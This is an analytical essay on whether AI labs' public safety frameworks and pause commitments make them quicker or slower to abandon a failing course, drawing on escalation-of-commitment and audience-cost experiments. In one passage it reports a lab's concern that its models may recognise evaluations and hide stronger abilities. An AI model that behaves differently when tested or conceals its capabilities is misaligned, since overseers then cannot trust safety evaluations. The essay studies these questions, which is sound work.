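# Do Public Safety Commitments Make AI Labs Slower or Quicker to Abandon a Failing Course?

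## What is escalation of commitment, and what do AI safety frameworks promise?

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action, or adding resources to it, despite evidence that it is failing, because of what one has already invested, decided or said. Most people know it as "throwing good money after bad". Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to make imaginary investment decisions. De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course.

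Frontier safety frameworks are much younger, with the first published in September 2023. In these public policies, developers of the most capable AI models set out how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply stated safeguards, or halt, if a model reaches a stated capability.

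A framework is therefore an early, public decision about when to stop. Research on escalation, which is largely about why people fail to stop, gives reasons to expect both that such a decision would help and that it would backfire.

### Staw's experiment

In 1976 Barry Staw, a researcher in organisational behaviour, published the experiment that started the field, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. In it, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois each read a case about a company with falling earnings and played the part of a financial officer. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Five years later in the case, the company had another $20 million, which the student could split between the divisions in any proportion.

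Staw varied who made the first choice and how it turned out. Half the students made the choice themselves, while the other half read that another financial officer had made it. Some students then saw figures showing that, in the five years between the two funding decisions, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further. The rest saw the opposite. Staw then measured how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

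The table shows his four averages beside those from *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment online with 400 Americans.

| Who made the first choice | Results since then | Staw, 1976 ($ million of 20) | Dhanda and colleagues ($ million of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.0 | 8.4 |
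| The participant | Good | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Another officer | Bad | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Another officer | Good | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In Staw's data, students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it almost two-thirds of the new money, while no other group gave its division even half. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing course when they are responsible for it, to justify their original decision.

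The 2025 results support only part of that. Participants again favoured their own choices over inherited ones, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.49 in 1976. But bad results had the opposite effect, with Staw's students giving a failing division 0.55 standard deviations more than a successful one and the new participants giving it 0.53 less. Being responsible for a failure had no detectable effect beyond the general preference for one's own choice.

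Earlier attempts had already cast doubt on the finding. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) adapted Staw's case materials, changing the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves, the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Across seven comparisons, participants reinvested on average 54 per cent of the money after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. In five of the seven, they reinvested less after bad results, the opposite of what escalation predicts.

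Armstrong and colleagues also objected to the task itself. The sensible investment is the one with the highest expected future return, but the case does not give enough information to work that out, so a student could defend putting money into either division. In the largest of their experiments, 61 per cent of participants said they would have liked more information. Staw's result therefore shows that responsibility and bad news changed what people did, but not that the people who spent $13 million were making a mistake.

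Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in the Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Participants put more money into the division that was doing better. The researchers had dropped one step of the original, in which the students who made the first choice also wrote a short justification of it. That omission might matter, since writing down one's reasons is a small commitment, though Armstrong and colleagues kept the step and still found little escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry, part of an online record of replications, lists the Polish attempt as failed and one other, from 2022, as mixed.

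The claim that bad news makes people invest more is thus fragile. There is better evidence that people favor their own earlier decisions, though the effect did not appear in Poland and is moderate where it does appear. This research predicts that people who launched a project at an AI company will be somewhat slower than outsiders to give it up, but not that they will ignore bad news.

### Why people persist

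Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People carry on because stopping would mean admitting to themselves that their first decision was wrong. They may also want to justify the decision to others. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may keep a project alive until it succeeds, which can be bad for the firm but rational for the manager.

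A second cause is sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that nobody can recover. In standard economic theory, they should not affect later decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this at a university theatre by selling season tickets to 60 customers, randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, full-price customers used 4.1 tickets each and discount customers used about 3.3. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly, so the effect seems to have faded within months.

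Their best-known example is closer to a corporate project. They asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a faster and cheaper one. When the company had already spent most of its $10 million budget and the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 students voted to spend the rest. When it had spent nothing and an employee proposed using the last $1 million to start such a plane, 10 of 60 voted yes.

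In a follow-up with the same two stories, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Students whose story included past spending put it at 41 per cent on average, and the others put it at 34, though both groups had the same facts about the plane's prospects. Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by the conclusion one wants to reach, would produce this difference. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from their decision to do so.

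People also use sunk costs to persuade others. When the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, one senator said that stopping the project after $1.1 billion had been invested would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

A third explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In their theory each further loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate the consequence with an example from the economist Richard Thaler. Two friends have tickets to a football game, one free and one bought for $12, and a blizzard begins. Let v be the value a person puts on a gain or a loss, g the game and c the cost of sitting in the storm. Suppose the two exactly balance, so that v(g) = −v(−c) and the friend with the free ticket does not mind whether he goes. The friend who paid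 compares two outcomes:

- going, worth v(g) + v(−(c + 12))
- staying at home, worth v(−12)

Because each additional loss hurts less, the storm hurts less on top of a $12 loss than it would alone, so going seems the better choice. Under the theory, people also find a certain loss especially painful. When they see a choice as one between a sure loss now and a possible larger loss later, they tend to gamble, even if they are unlikely to recover what they lost.

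The last main explanation is that people want to finish what they started. In the radar-plane story, the money spent and the project's closeness to completion go together, so either could explain the votes. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two in experiments published in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered more than the amount spent.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman, Conlon and two colleagues, sorted the causes of escalation into features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressures and the structure of the organisation. Both sunk costs and personal responsibility were associated with more escalation on average. This is better evidence than any single experiment, but a meta-analysis inherits any bias in what journals publish, and this one predates the large replications of Staw's task.

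### What a frontier safety framework promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It has rewritten the policy several times since, but the original shows the parts most clearly. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed its own models of the time at level 2.

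Level 3 began at a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers the "then" part of the commitment. A model would cross it if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what a person could do with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test its models for this during training each time the effective computing power behind them grew fourfold, and also every three months. It intended the tests to give warning somewhat before a model became dangerous.

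If a new model turned out to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need two sets of safeguards. First, its security would have to be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Second, Anthropic would have to put strong measures against misuse in place, and it could not release the model if expert testers, trying hard to get round those measures, still found a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

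Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. This kind of commitment is the closest thing in a safety framework to what management researchers call a stopping rule, a limit set in advance at which a project must end or change.

In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic kept an escape clause, a provision that let it relax its commitments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could also amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Economists call a decision meant to limit or fix one's own later choice a precommitment, and this one was binding only as long as the company chose not to rewrite it.

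Anthropic also kept the job of declaring that a model has reached a threshold, or may have reached one. This takes judgement because the threshold describes risk in the world, while the evidence consists of test scores, expert opinion and trials with volunteers.

Much of the thinking behind the policy came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR published a general description of responsible scaling policies and urged other developers to adopt them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

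The term "if-then commitment" comes mostly from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2024, he used the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether or when such a model will exist may still agree on what a developer should do if it does, and the promise requires little of the developer if it never does. Karnofsky also thought naming the condition early would help, since good safeguards take time to build. He expected the first commitments to be rough and wanted companies to be able to revise them.

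By then governments had taken up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each was to publish a framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

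METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

### Two opposed expectations

Safety commitments might make labs quicker to stop because a company sets its threshold before it has spent heavily on the model and before any team has staked its reputation on a release. Once the model arrives, the company has to decide whether the condition has been met, rather than whether stopping would be worth the loss. That question is narrower, and outsiders can at least partly check the answer. An early limit may even make self-justification a reason to stop, since executives who promised to halt at a certain point can present halting there as proof that their plan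 works, without admitting that anyone made a mistake.

The less hopeful expectation is that a public promise makes a company slower to abandon a failing course, because the company has one more past decision to defend to customers, governments and its own staff. If reaching a threshold means an expensive delay, the people who judge the test results have a reason to conclude that the model hasn't reached it. The students who rated a doomed aeroplane's chances at 41 per cent instead of 34 had much less at stake, and they weren't deciding whether a rule applied to their own project. The framework itself can also become the failing course. A threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may measure the wrong thing or require safeguards that do little good, and a company that has praised its policy in public may keep defending it because a correction would look like a broken promise.

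## What would count as escalation at an AI lab?

A lab with a safety framework is pursuing at least three courses of action at once. It trains and releases models, it relies on particular tests and safeguards to keep them from doing harm, and it follows a written policy. Any of these can fail while the other two go well, and different evidence would reveal each failure. Saying that a lab escalated therefore means little without specifying which course it should have left.

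### Three courses of action

Training or releasing a dangerous model is the case closest to Staw's experiment. The lab has spent heavily and carries on even though its tests suggest that the model could do serious harm that the available safeguards would not prevent. It could de-escalate by scrapping the model, delaying it or restricting who may use it.

A lab can also keep relying on a test or safeguard that does not work. Biology tests, for example, are reassuring only while models fail them. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly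 because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Anthropic publicly admitted that the quick tests were no longer enough, but a lab that kept treating them as reassurance, perhaps because it had built a team and a review process around them, would be escalating.

It is harder to notice that a test has failed when the results still look good. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of the company's safety argument, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Either would make a good result weaker evidence of safety. Admitting such a weakness is the opposite of escalation, but it would count as escalation if evidence of the weakness mounted and the company still gave the results the same weight.

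The third course is keeping a framework that no longer serves safety. Anthropic's earlier policy pointed towards safeguards for later models that it came to think no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would undermine the intent of the policy. Keeping an unworkable rule would be escalation, but people usually disagree about whether a particular rule is unworkable or only expensive.

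A single event can count as escalation on one of these courses and de-escalation on another. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was de-escalation on the policy, because the company gave up a rule it had defended for more than two years, but it also made it easier to carry on with the models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

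Williams and Freund saw three options for a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause, keeping its promise and abandoning the risky course. It could invoke the promise's escape clause, keeping both the promise and the course. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and continue the course. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

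A company might also drop a rigid rule and still slow down. Anthropic did something like this in November 2026, when it delayed the first long stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Dropping the promise did not by itself count as escalation in developing the models, because escalation requires evidence that the course is failing. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models to be low. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed about the models that existed in mid-July. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to escalate later if such evidence appears.

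### When persisting is reasonable

Some researchers doubt that outsiders can identify escalation. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* (1988), Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues set out Michael Bowen's argument from a year earlier that information can show a project is failing only if the decision-maker already had a credible standard to compare it with. Without that standard, whether the project is failing is a matter of opinion. They also complained that researchers had never explained how a project could be both failing and uncertain. If the outcome is still open, someone who puts in more money may just disagree about the odds of success.

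Their case was Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its expected operating loss passed $300 million. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross treated it as a model case of escalation, saying the provincial premier, William Bennett, had staked his career on the fair. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the aims had always included tourism, foreign trade and lasting improvements to the site, so an operating loss did not make the fair a failure. He had good political reason to remember the aims that way. But nobody had set a loss at which the province would withdraw, so neither side could prove it was right.

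An if-then commitment supplies the standard that Bowen found missing, and a better one than a promise to stop on reaching a certain belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive, said that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only Anthropic can know when it believes that, whereas people outside the company can at least argue about whether a model has crossed a published capability threshold. The biology tests show that such an argument may last a long time.

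Even with a clear standard, carrying on after a setback can be sensible. A 1986 study by Bruce McCain, which Radzicki and colleagues discuss, treated reinvestment as a way of learning. Investors learn more about the cause from each failure, and they withdraw once they conclude that the strategy itself is to blame. Gwern collects further reasons in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. Switching to a new project costs money, and someone who abandons every project whenever a better one appears never finishes any.

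Past spending can also help show whether a project is worth continuing. Gwern quotes an argument by the economist Preston McAfee and colleagues about projects whose total cost nobody knows in advance, where each further month of work has some chance of completing the project. If that chance rises as work accumulates, a long history is a reason to continue, and if it falls, a reason to give up. Past work is irrelevant only if the chance stays constant. So a lab that keeps repairing a safeguard may be close to success after two failed trials, but probably is not after twenty.

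A lab's decision should therefore be judged by what the lab knew when it made it. METR's review applied this test to Anthropic's July models. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold "at the time". METR was criticizing how Anthropic read the evidence, and the models' later behavior doesn't determine whether that criticism is right.

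### A worked example

Suppose a lab has spent $900 million on a model. Finishing it would cost another $100 million and bring in $300 million. After new tests, the lab's staff put the chance of an accident that would cost the company $1,000 million at 30 per cent, which makes an expected loss of $300 million. In millions of dollars, the choice is:

- continue: 300 − 100 − 300 = −100
- stop: 0

The lab should stop. The 900 is spent either way, and subtracting it from both options gives −900 for stopping and −1,000 for continuing, so stopping is still better by 100. Past spending matters only through what it has changed, which in this case is the cost of finishing, now 100 instead of 1,000. An executive who finishes the model to avoid wasting the 900 is escalating, and that decision would still have been wrong if no accident happened, although these odds give a 70 per cent chance of avoiding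 one. If the tests had put the chance of an accident at 5 per cent, continuing would have been worth 150, and a lab that continued and then had an accident would have been unlucky.

The 30 per cent estimate is the weak point. Continuing breaks even at 20 per cent, so people who want to finish the model need only argue the estimate down by ten points, without denying the danger. A shift of seven points, as large as the one Arkes and Blumer found, would lower the estimate to 23 per cent and the loss from continuing to 30.

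Now suppose the lab has a safety framework. It cannot stop on safety grounds without declaring that a threshold has been crossed, and that declaration triggers a wider pause, which covers its other models and costs 200.

- keep quiet and continue: −100
- declare and stop: −200

A lab that considers only its own finances now keeps quiet and finishes a model it would have abandoned if it had promised nothing. To an outsider this looks just like escalation, but the 900 doesn't affect the lab's decision. Williams and Freund list the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0.

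The risk of exposure can reverse this result. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that outsiders discover the silence, which would cost the lab 400 in fines and lost customers. That adds an expected cost of 200, so the expected value of keeping quiet falls to −300 and declaring becomes the better choice. Declaring is better whenever the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. With these figures, that holds even if only the accident itself could expose the lab, since the chance of exposure would then be 30 per cent and the expected value of keeping quiet would be −220.

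In practice, the likelihood of exposure depends a good deal on the lab. Because Anthropic had given METR extensive access to private data, METR could say that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explained that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. Readers therefore learned of the disagreement but could not settle it. If a lab admitted no reviewers, readers would be less likely to learn of a disagreement at all.

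Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The timing fits the example, but the company had already warned investors that it might meet the threshold "imminently". Declaring also required less of the company than before. Under version 3.0, a model reaching this threshold committed Anthropic to pursue its published safety goals, but not to pause. In the example, reducing the loss from the wider pause from 200 to 50 would make declaring better than silence even with no chance of exposure. A lab can make itself more honest this way, but it gives up most of the pause.

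The largest omission from these sums is harm to other people. The 1,000 is only the lab's own loss from an accident. Suppose everyone else would lose 5,000. At a 30 per cent chance of an accident, that adds an expected loss of 1,500, which the lab would not bear unless courts or regulators made it. At a 10 per cent chance, continuing would be worth 100 to the lab but −400 once the harm to others is counted. A lab that continued in that case would be judging its own interests correctly while putting other people at risk. By its own accounts it would not be escalating, and a cure for the sunk cost effect would not help. The example also omits benefits to others, which would count in favour of continuing.

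It also offers only two choices, but a lab can instead declare that a model has met a threshold and carry on with better safeguards. OpenAI did this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had met its highest threshold for cyberattack abilities and that it was preparing a release. The cost of a pause is also a guess. Anthropic's shares rose when it revealed its training delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though a delay of some weeks costs much less than an open-ended pause.

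### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Outsiders rarely see a lab's estimates. They see that it released a model or rewrote a rule, and escalation is only one possible reason.

Competition can also explain why a lab persists. Gwern argues that the convincing cases of sunk cost behaviour come from organisations, and that competition probably explains them better than psychology does. Anthropic gave a competitive reason for version 3.0, saying that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. A lab in that position may know that its course is dangerous but think that stopping would be worse.

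A lab may also have learned something that ought to change its policy. Anthropic, for example, said it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected.

A lab may never have meant its promise to bind. Anthropic once described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it kept an escape clause and the power to amend the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its promises when it revised them. If nobody inside a lab ever expected to pause, the lab was never committed to pausing, and dropping the promise is not evidence for or against escalation.

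More than one of these can be true of the same decision. A lab's stated reasons do little to distinguish them, because a company in any of the four positions could say it had learned from experience. The timing and direction of its changes are better evidence, as is any sign of who inside the company wanted them.

| Explanation | What the lab does as a threshold comes near | When it changes its rules | What would count against the explanation |
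|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The people who launched the project read the tests more hopefully than newcomers do, and persist more the more they have spent | Late, because a change would mean admitting a mistake | New leaders with nothing to justify make the same choice |
| Competition | It carries on if rivals are close, and slows down if it has a clear lead or they slow down too | When rivals move ahead without similar safeguards | It carries on after its rivals have stopped |
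| Honest learning | It declares the threshold, or explains what it is unsure of, even at some cost | When new evidence arrives, tightening some rules and loosening others | Every change makes the next release easier |
| A promise never meant to bind | It keeps the promise while that is cheap, and has no plan or budget for a pause | Shortly before a rule would start to cost it something | It bears a large cost to keep a promise that it could have rewritten |

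## Does taking a public position make people persist or withdraw?

Suppose a manager publicly promises that her company will build a factory, and also that it will abandon the project if the cost passes $50 million. If the cost then reaches $60 million and she mainly wants to look consistent, her promise to build is a reason to continue, while her promise to quit at a limit is a reason to stop.

The best-known experiments on publicity and escalation concern promises to pursue a course. They cannot show that a public limit would fail, because the wish to look consistent with a limit would favour stopping. The evidence on public limits is less direct, and some of it comes from research on how voters treat presidents who break their word.

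### Promising to pursue a course

Frederick Fox and Barry Staw tested the effect of outside pressure in 1979. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of Staw's 1981 review of the field, describes how business students played administrators deciding how much to put into a policy. Fox and Staw varied whether the administrator's job was secure and whether the policy had met severe resistance. They expected people who might lose their jobs, or who had pushed through something unpopular, to be especially anxious not to be seen failing. After bad results, administrators who faced both job insecurity and resistance to the policy were the most likely to put in more resources.

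This fits the idea that people escalate to look competent to others as well as to themselves. But Fox and Staw varied how much a failure would hurt the administrator, not whether the original decision was public.

*Managerial Overcommitment in Corporate Acquisition Processes* (Haunschild, Davis-Blake and Fichman, 1994) reports an experiment that varied whether a decision to acquire a company was public. Participants began to buy a company in a simulated acquisition and then received negative information about it. They could continue or withdraw and invest elsewhere. They were more committed to the purchase when they were personally responsible for choosing the target, when other buyers were competing for it, and when the decision to acquire it was public.

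Persisting because of a rival was not necessarily a mistake, since the rival's interest may be a sign that the target is worth more than the bad news suggests. Persisting because of publicity is harder to defend, because a company is worth the same whether or not outsiders know that someone wants to buy it. A manager may still have selfish reasons to avoid backing out publicly. Haunschild and colleagues advised firms to limit news of impending acquisitions, and to assign different people to choose the target and to investigate it.

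Observers seem to reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) gave 429 American adults a version of the radar-plane story in which a chief executive makes the decision. Half read that the executive finished the product, and half read that the executive cut the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who carried on 0.41 standard deviations higher for integrity and 0.40 higher for benevolence. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

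In a second experiment, 602 people decided how much of a small bonus to entrust to a stranger who had supposedly faced the same decision. They sent 60 per cent of it to strangers who had carried on and 47 per cent to those who had quit.

Dorison and colleagues tested whether people escalate more when others are watching, as executives who expected this reaction might, and found no sign of it. In their third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves. Some read that a partner would see their decision and could consider it when sending them money, while others read that it would stay private. The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95 per cent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). The researchers suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them, and so behave the same way in private.

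This result doesn't directly contradict the acquisition study. Dorison and colleagues varied whether anyone would see the participant's next decision, whereas Haunschild and colleagues varied whether the decision to buy was public. Wanting to live up to an earlier announcement may affect people's decisions more than knowing that others will see what they do next.

Other attempts to link escalation with saving face have also had mixed results. *Factors Affecting Entrapment Bias* (Karavanov, 2006), a doctoral thesis that studied 236 undergraduates, did not confirm earlier findings that concern for face and a need for justification lead people to persist. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a finding that overconfident people were more prone to escalate in public but not in private, so publicity may affect some people much more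 than others. The evidence gives some reason to expect a lab to defend a course it has announced, but it is too inconsistent to show how strong this effect would be.

### Promising to stop at a limit

The executive in the product story never said when they would stop. Dorison and colleagues predicted that observers would trust people who carried on, partly because observers judge integrity by whether actions match words. If the executive had promised at the start to cancel the product once a rival released a better one, the same reasoning would favour cancelling it.

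In *A way for decision-makers to ensure things don't escalate*, management professor Fréry (2022) recommends that leaders state the largest loss they will accept before a project begins. He thinks publicly reversing a decision is among the most damaging things leaders can do to their reputations, and that nobody can easily accuse them of inconsistency if they stop at a limit they had already stated. He offers this as an opinion, without experimental evidence. His limit is also a sum of money, which an accountant can check, whereas deciding whether a lab's capability threshold has been reached takes judgement.

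Some experimental evidence, from research on "entrapment", suggests that an audience can encourage restraint. Entrapment is some psychologists' name for escalation by people who feel they must justify what they have already spent. In one experiment, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981), in *Face-saving and entrapment*, told half the participants about the virtues of investing conservatively and the other half about the advantages of investing a considerable amount. The second group invested more than twice as much.

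The advice had more effect on people with high social anxiety, who worry about how others see them. Anxious participants in front of a large audience followed it more closely than relaxed participants in front of a small one. If people do what they think their audience approves of, being watched could lead them to spend more or less, depending on what they have heard.

However, that comparison changed both the people and the audience, so we cannot tell from it how much the audience contributed. The participants were also following an experimenter's advice rather than keeping a limit they had announced. In a second experiment, Brockner and colleagues found that people invested less when the costs of investing seemed more important, while the importance of the reward made no difference.

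Other people can also make someone persist longer. In one experiment in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps* (Rubin, Brockner and colleagues, 1980), participants paid for each tick of a counter in the hope of a cash award, and could quit at any time. Entrapment was greater in the social versions of the task. In one of the two experiments, it was also greater when people could continue without actively choosing to. A promise to halt unless certain safeguards are in place could help a lab avoid this trap, because the lab would have to actively decide to continue.

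This evidence shows that the effect of publicity on persistence depends on what people believe the audience wants from them. It does not settle whether people keep to limits they have set, with or without an audience.

### How voters treat broken promises

Political scientists have studied how audiences respond to public commitments. In 1994 James Fearon developed the idea of audience costs, the penalty leaders face at home for publicly threatening another country and then backing down. Leaders' threats become more believable if they expect this penalty.

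Such costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, therefore put experiments into opinion surveys. Respondents read about a president facing a foreign crisis and said whether they approved of how the president handled it. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president threatened force and then did nothing than when the president stayed out from the start. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

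Levy, McKoy and colleagues added the opposite case in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans online and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370. Everyone read a scenario in which one country had invaded another. The president either threatened to send troops if the attack continued or said that the United States would stay out. The attack then continued, and the president either sent troops or did not.

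Some respondents also read that a president who changed course had received new information about the country's interests, and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows the percentage of each group that approved.

| What the president first said | What the president then did | No reason given | New information and expert support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53 | not tested |
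| Threatened to send troops | Did not send troops | 29 | 65 |
| Promised to stay out | Stayed out | 51 | not tested |
| Promised to stay out | Sent troops | 41 | 51 |

Levy and colleagues compared presidents who made the same final decision about sending troops. An earlier threat to send troops lowered approval by 22 points for presidents who then sent none, and an earlier promise to stay out lowered it by 12 points for those who then sent them.

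After a president threatened to send troops, sending them was 24 points more popular than doing nothing, but after he promised to stay out, doing nothing was 10 points more popular. This is the clearest evidence here that a public statement can create pressure for action or for restraint, depending on what the speaker has promised. However, it measures what voters say they would reward, not what leaders do.

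The penalty largely disappeared when the president had a good reason for changing course. Approval was 65 per cent for a president who dropped a threat after receiving new information, compared with 51 per cent for one who had never made the threat. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, new information raised approval from 41 to 51 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent for a president who threatened to send troops and then sent them.

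Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had found a similar pattern in 2012. In their experiment, according to Levy and colleagues, 39 per cent approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33 per cent approved of one who had stayed out from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a study of voters under Donald Trump, also found that a president could reduce the penalty by presenting a retreat as in the national interest.

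In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the effects of the new information and the experts' support separately. Each reduced the penalty, and new information reduced it slightly more. They suggest two reasons why voters might punish a dropped threat more than a broken promise to stay out. Respondents who received no explanation were 8 points more likely to assume the president had learned something when he joined a war than when he backed away from one. The threat also named the event that would trigger it, which made a failure to act easier to recognise.

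Audience costs are stronger in some settings than in others. Casler and Clark, in *Trade Rage*, ran a similar experiment on tariffs and found that Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down. People may welcome the end of a commitment they never liked. *Untying Hands* (2021), an experiment on international threats, found that the other side could also reduce a leader's audience costs for backing down, for example by offering reassurance.

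Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* identifies a different problem with Tomz's experiment. Tomz had shown that voters penalise leaders for backing down, but he had not compared this with the political penalty for going to war. The penalty for backing down could therefore be too small to change what a leader does.

### What a lab's two promises add up to

AI labs make both kinds of promise. They tell investors, customers and staff that they will build the most capable models, and their frameworks describe conditions under which they will add safeguards or halt.

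The promises conflict only when a model is ready before its safeguards are. Halting then disappoints the people who expected a new model, while continuing breaks the promise to halt unless the lab avoids declaring that the model has reached the threshold.

The presidents in the surveys had no such way out, because respondents were told as fact that the attack had continued. The public usually learns from the lab whether a model has crossed a threshold, so audience costs, like the fines in the $900 million example, favour halting only if outsiders are likely to find out that the threshold was crossed.

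The surveys also suggest that a lab could abandon either promise with little backlash if it had a convincing explanation. That is encouraging if the lab wants to cancel a dangerous model it has praised in public, since it can point to new test results. But it can also use new information to justify dropping a pause commitment, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it cited what it had learned since writing its policy. AI changes so quickly that a lab will nearly always have new information to cite.

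Respondents read that the information was real and that experts agreed with the president. A lab's audience may not believe that the lab's information is real or that experts agree with the lab, particularly if independent evaluators object in public.

It is unclear which of the two penalties in the surveys a lab should expect for breaking a promise to halt. Such a promise names a trigger, as the president's threat did, but it commits the lab to restraint, as the promise to stay out did. The experiments were not designed to separate these features, so the figures of 22 and 12 points are not forecasts for AI companies.

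The samples and stakes also limit what we can infer. Fox and Staw studied business students, and Karavanov studied undergraduates. That may matter less than it seems, since Haunschild and colleagues found that neither work experience nor acquisition experience affected their results. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested two pieces of advice, based mainly on student experiments, in a functioning organisation. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make later decisions, but none for lowering the risk that a project would fail.

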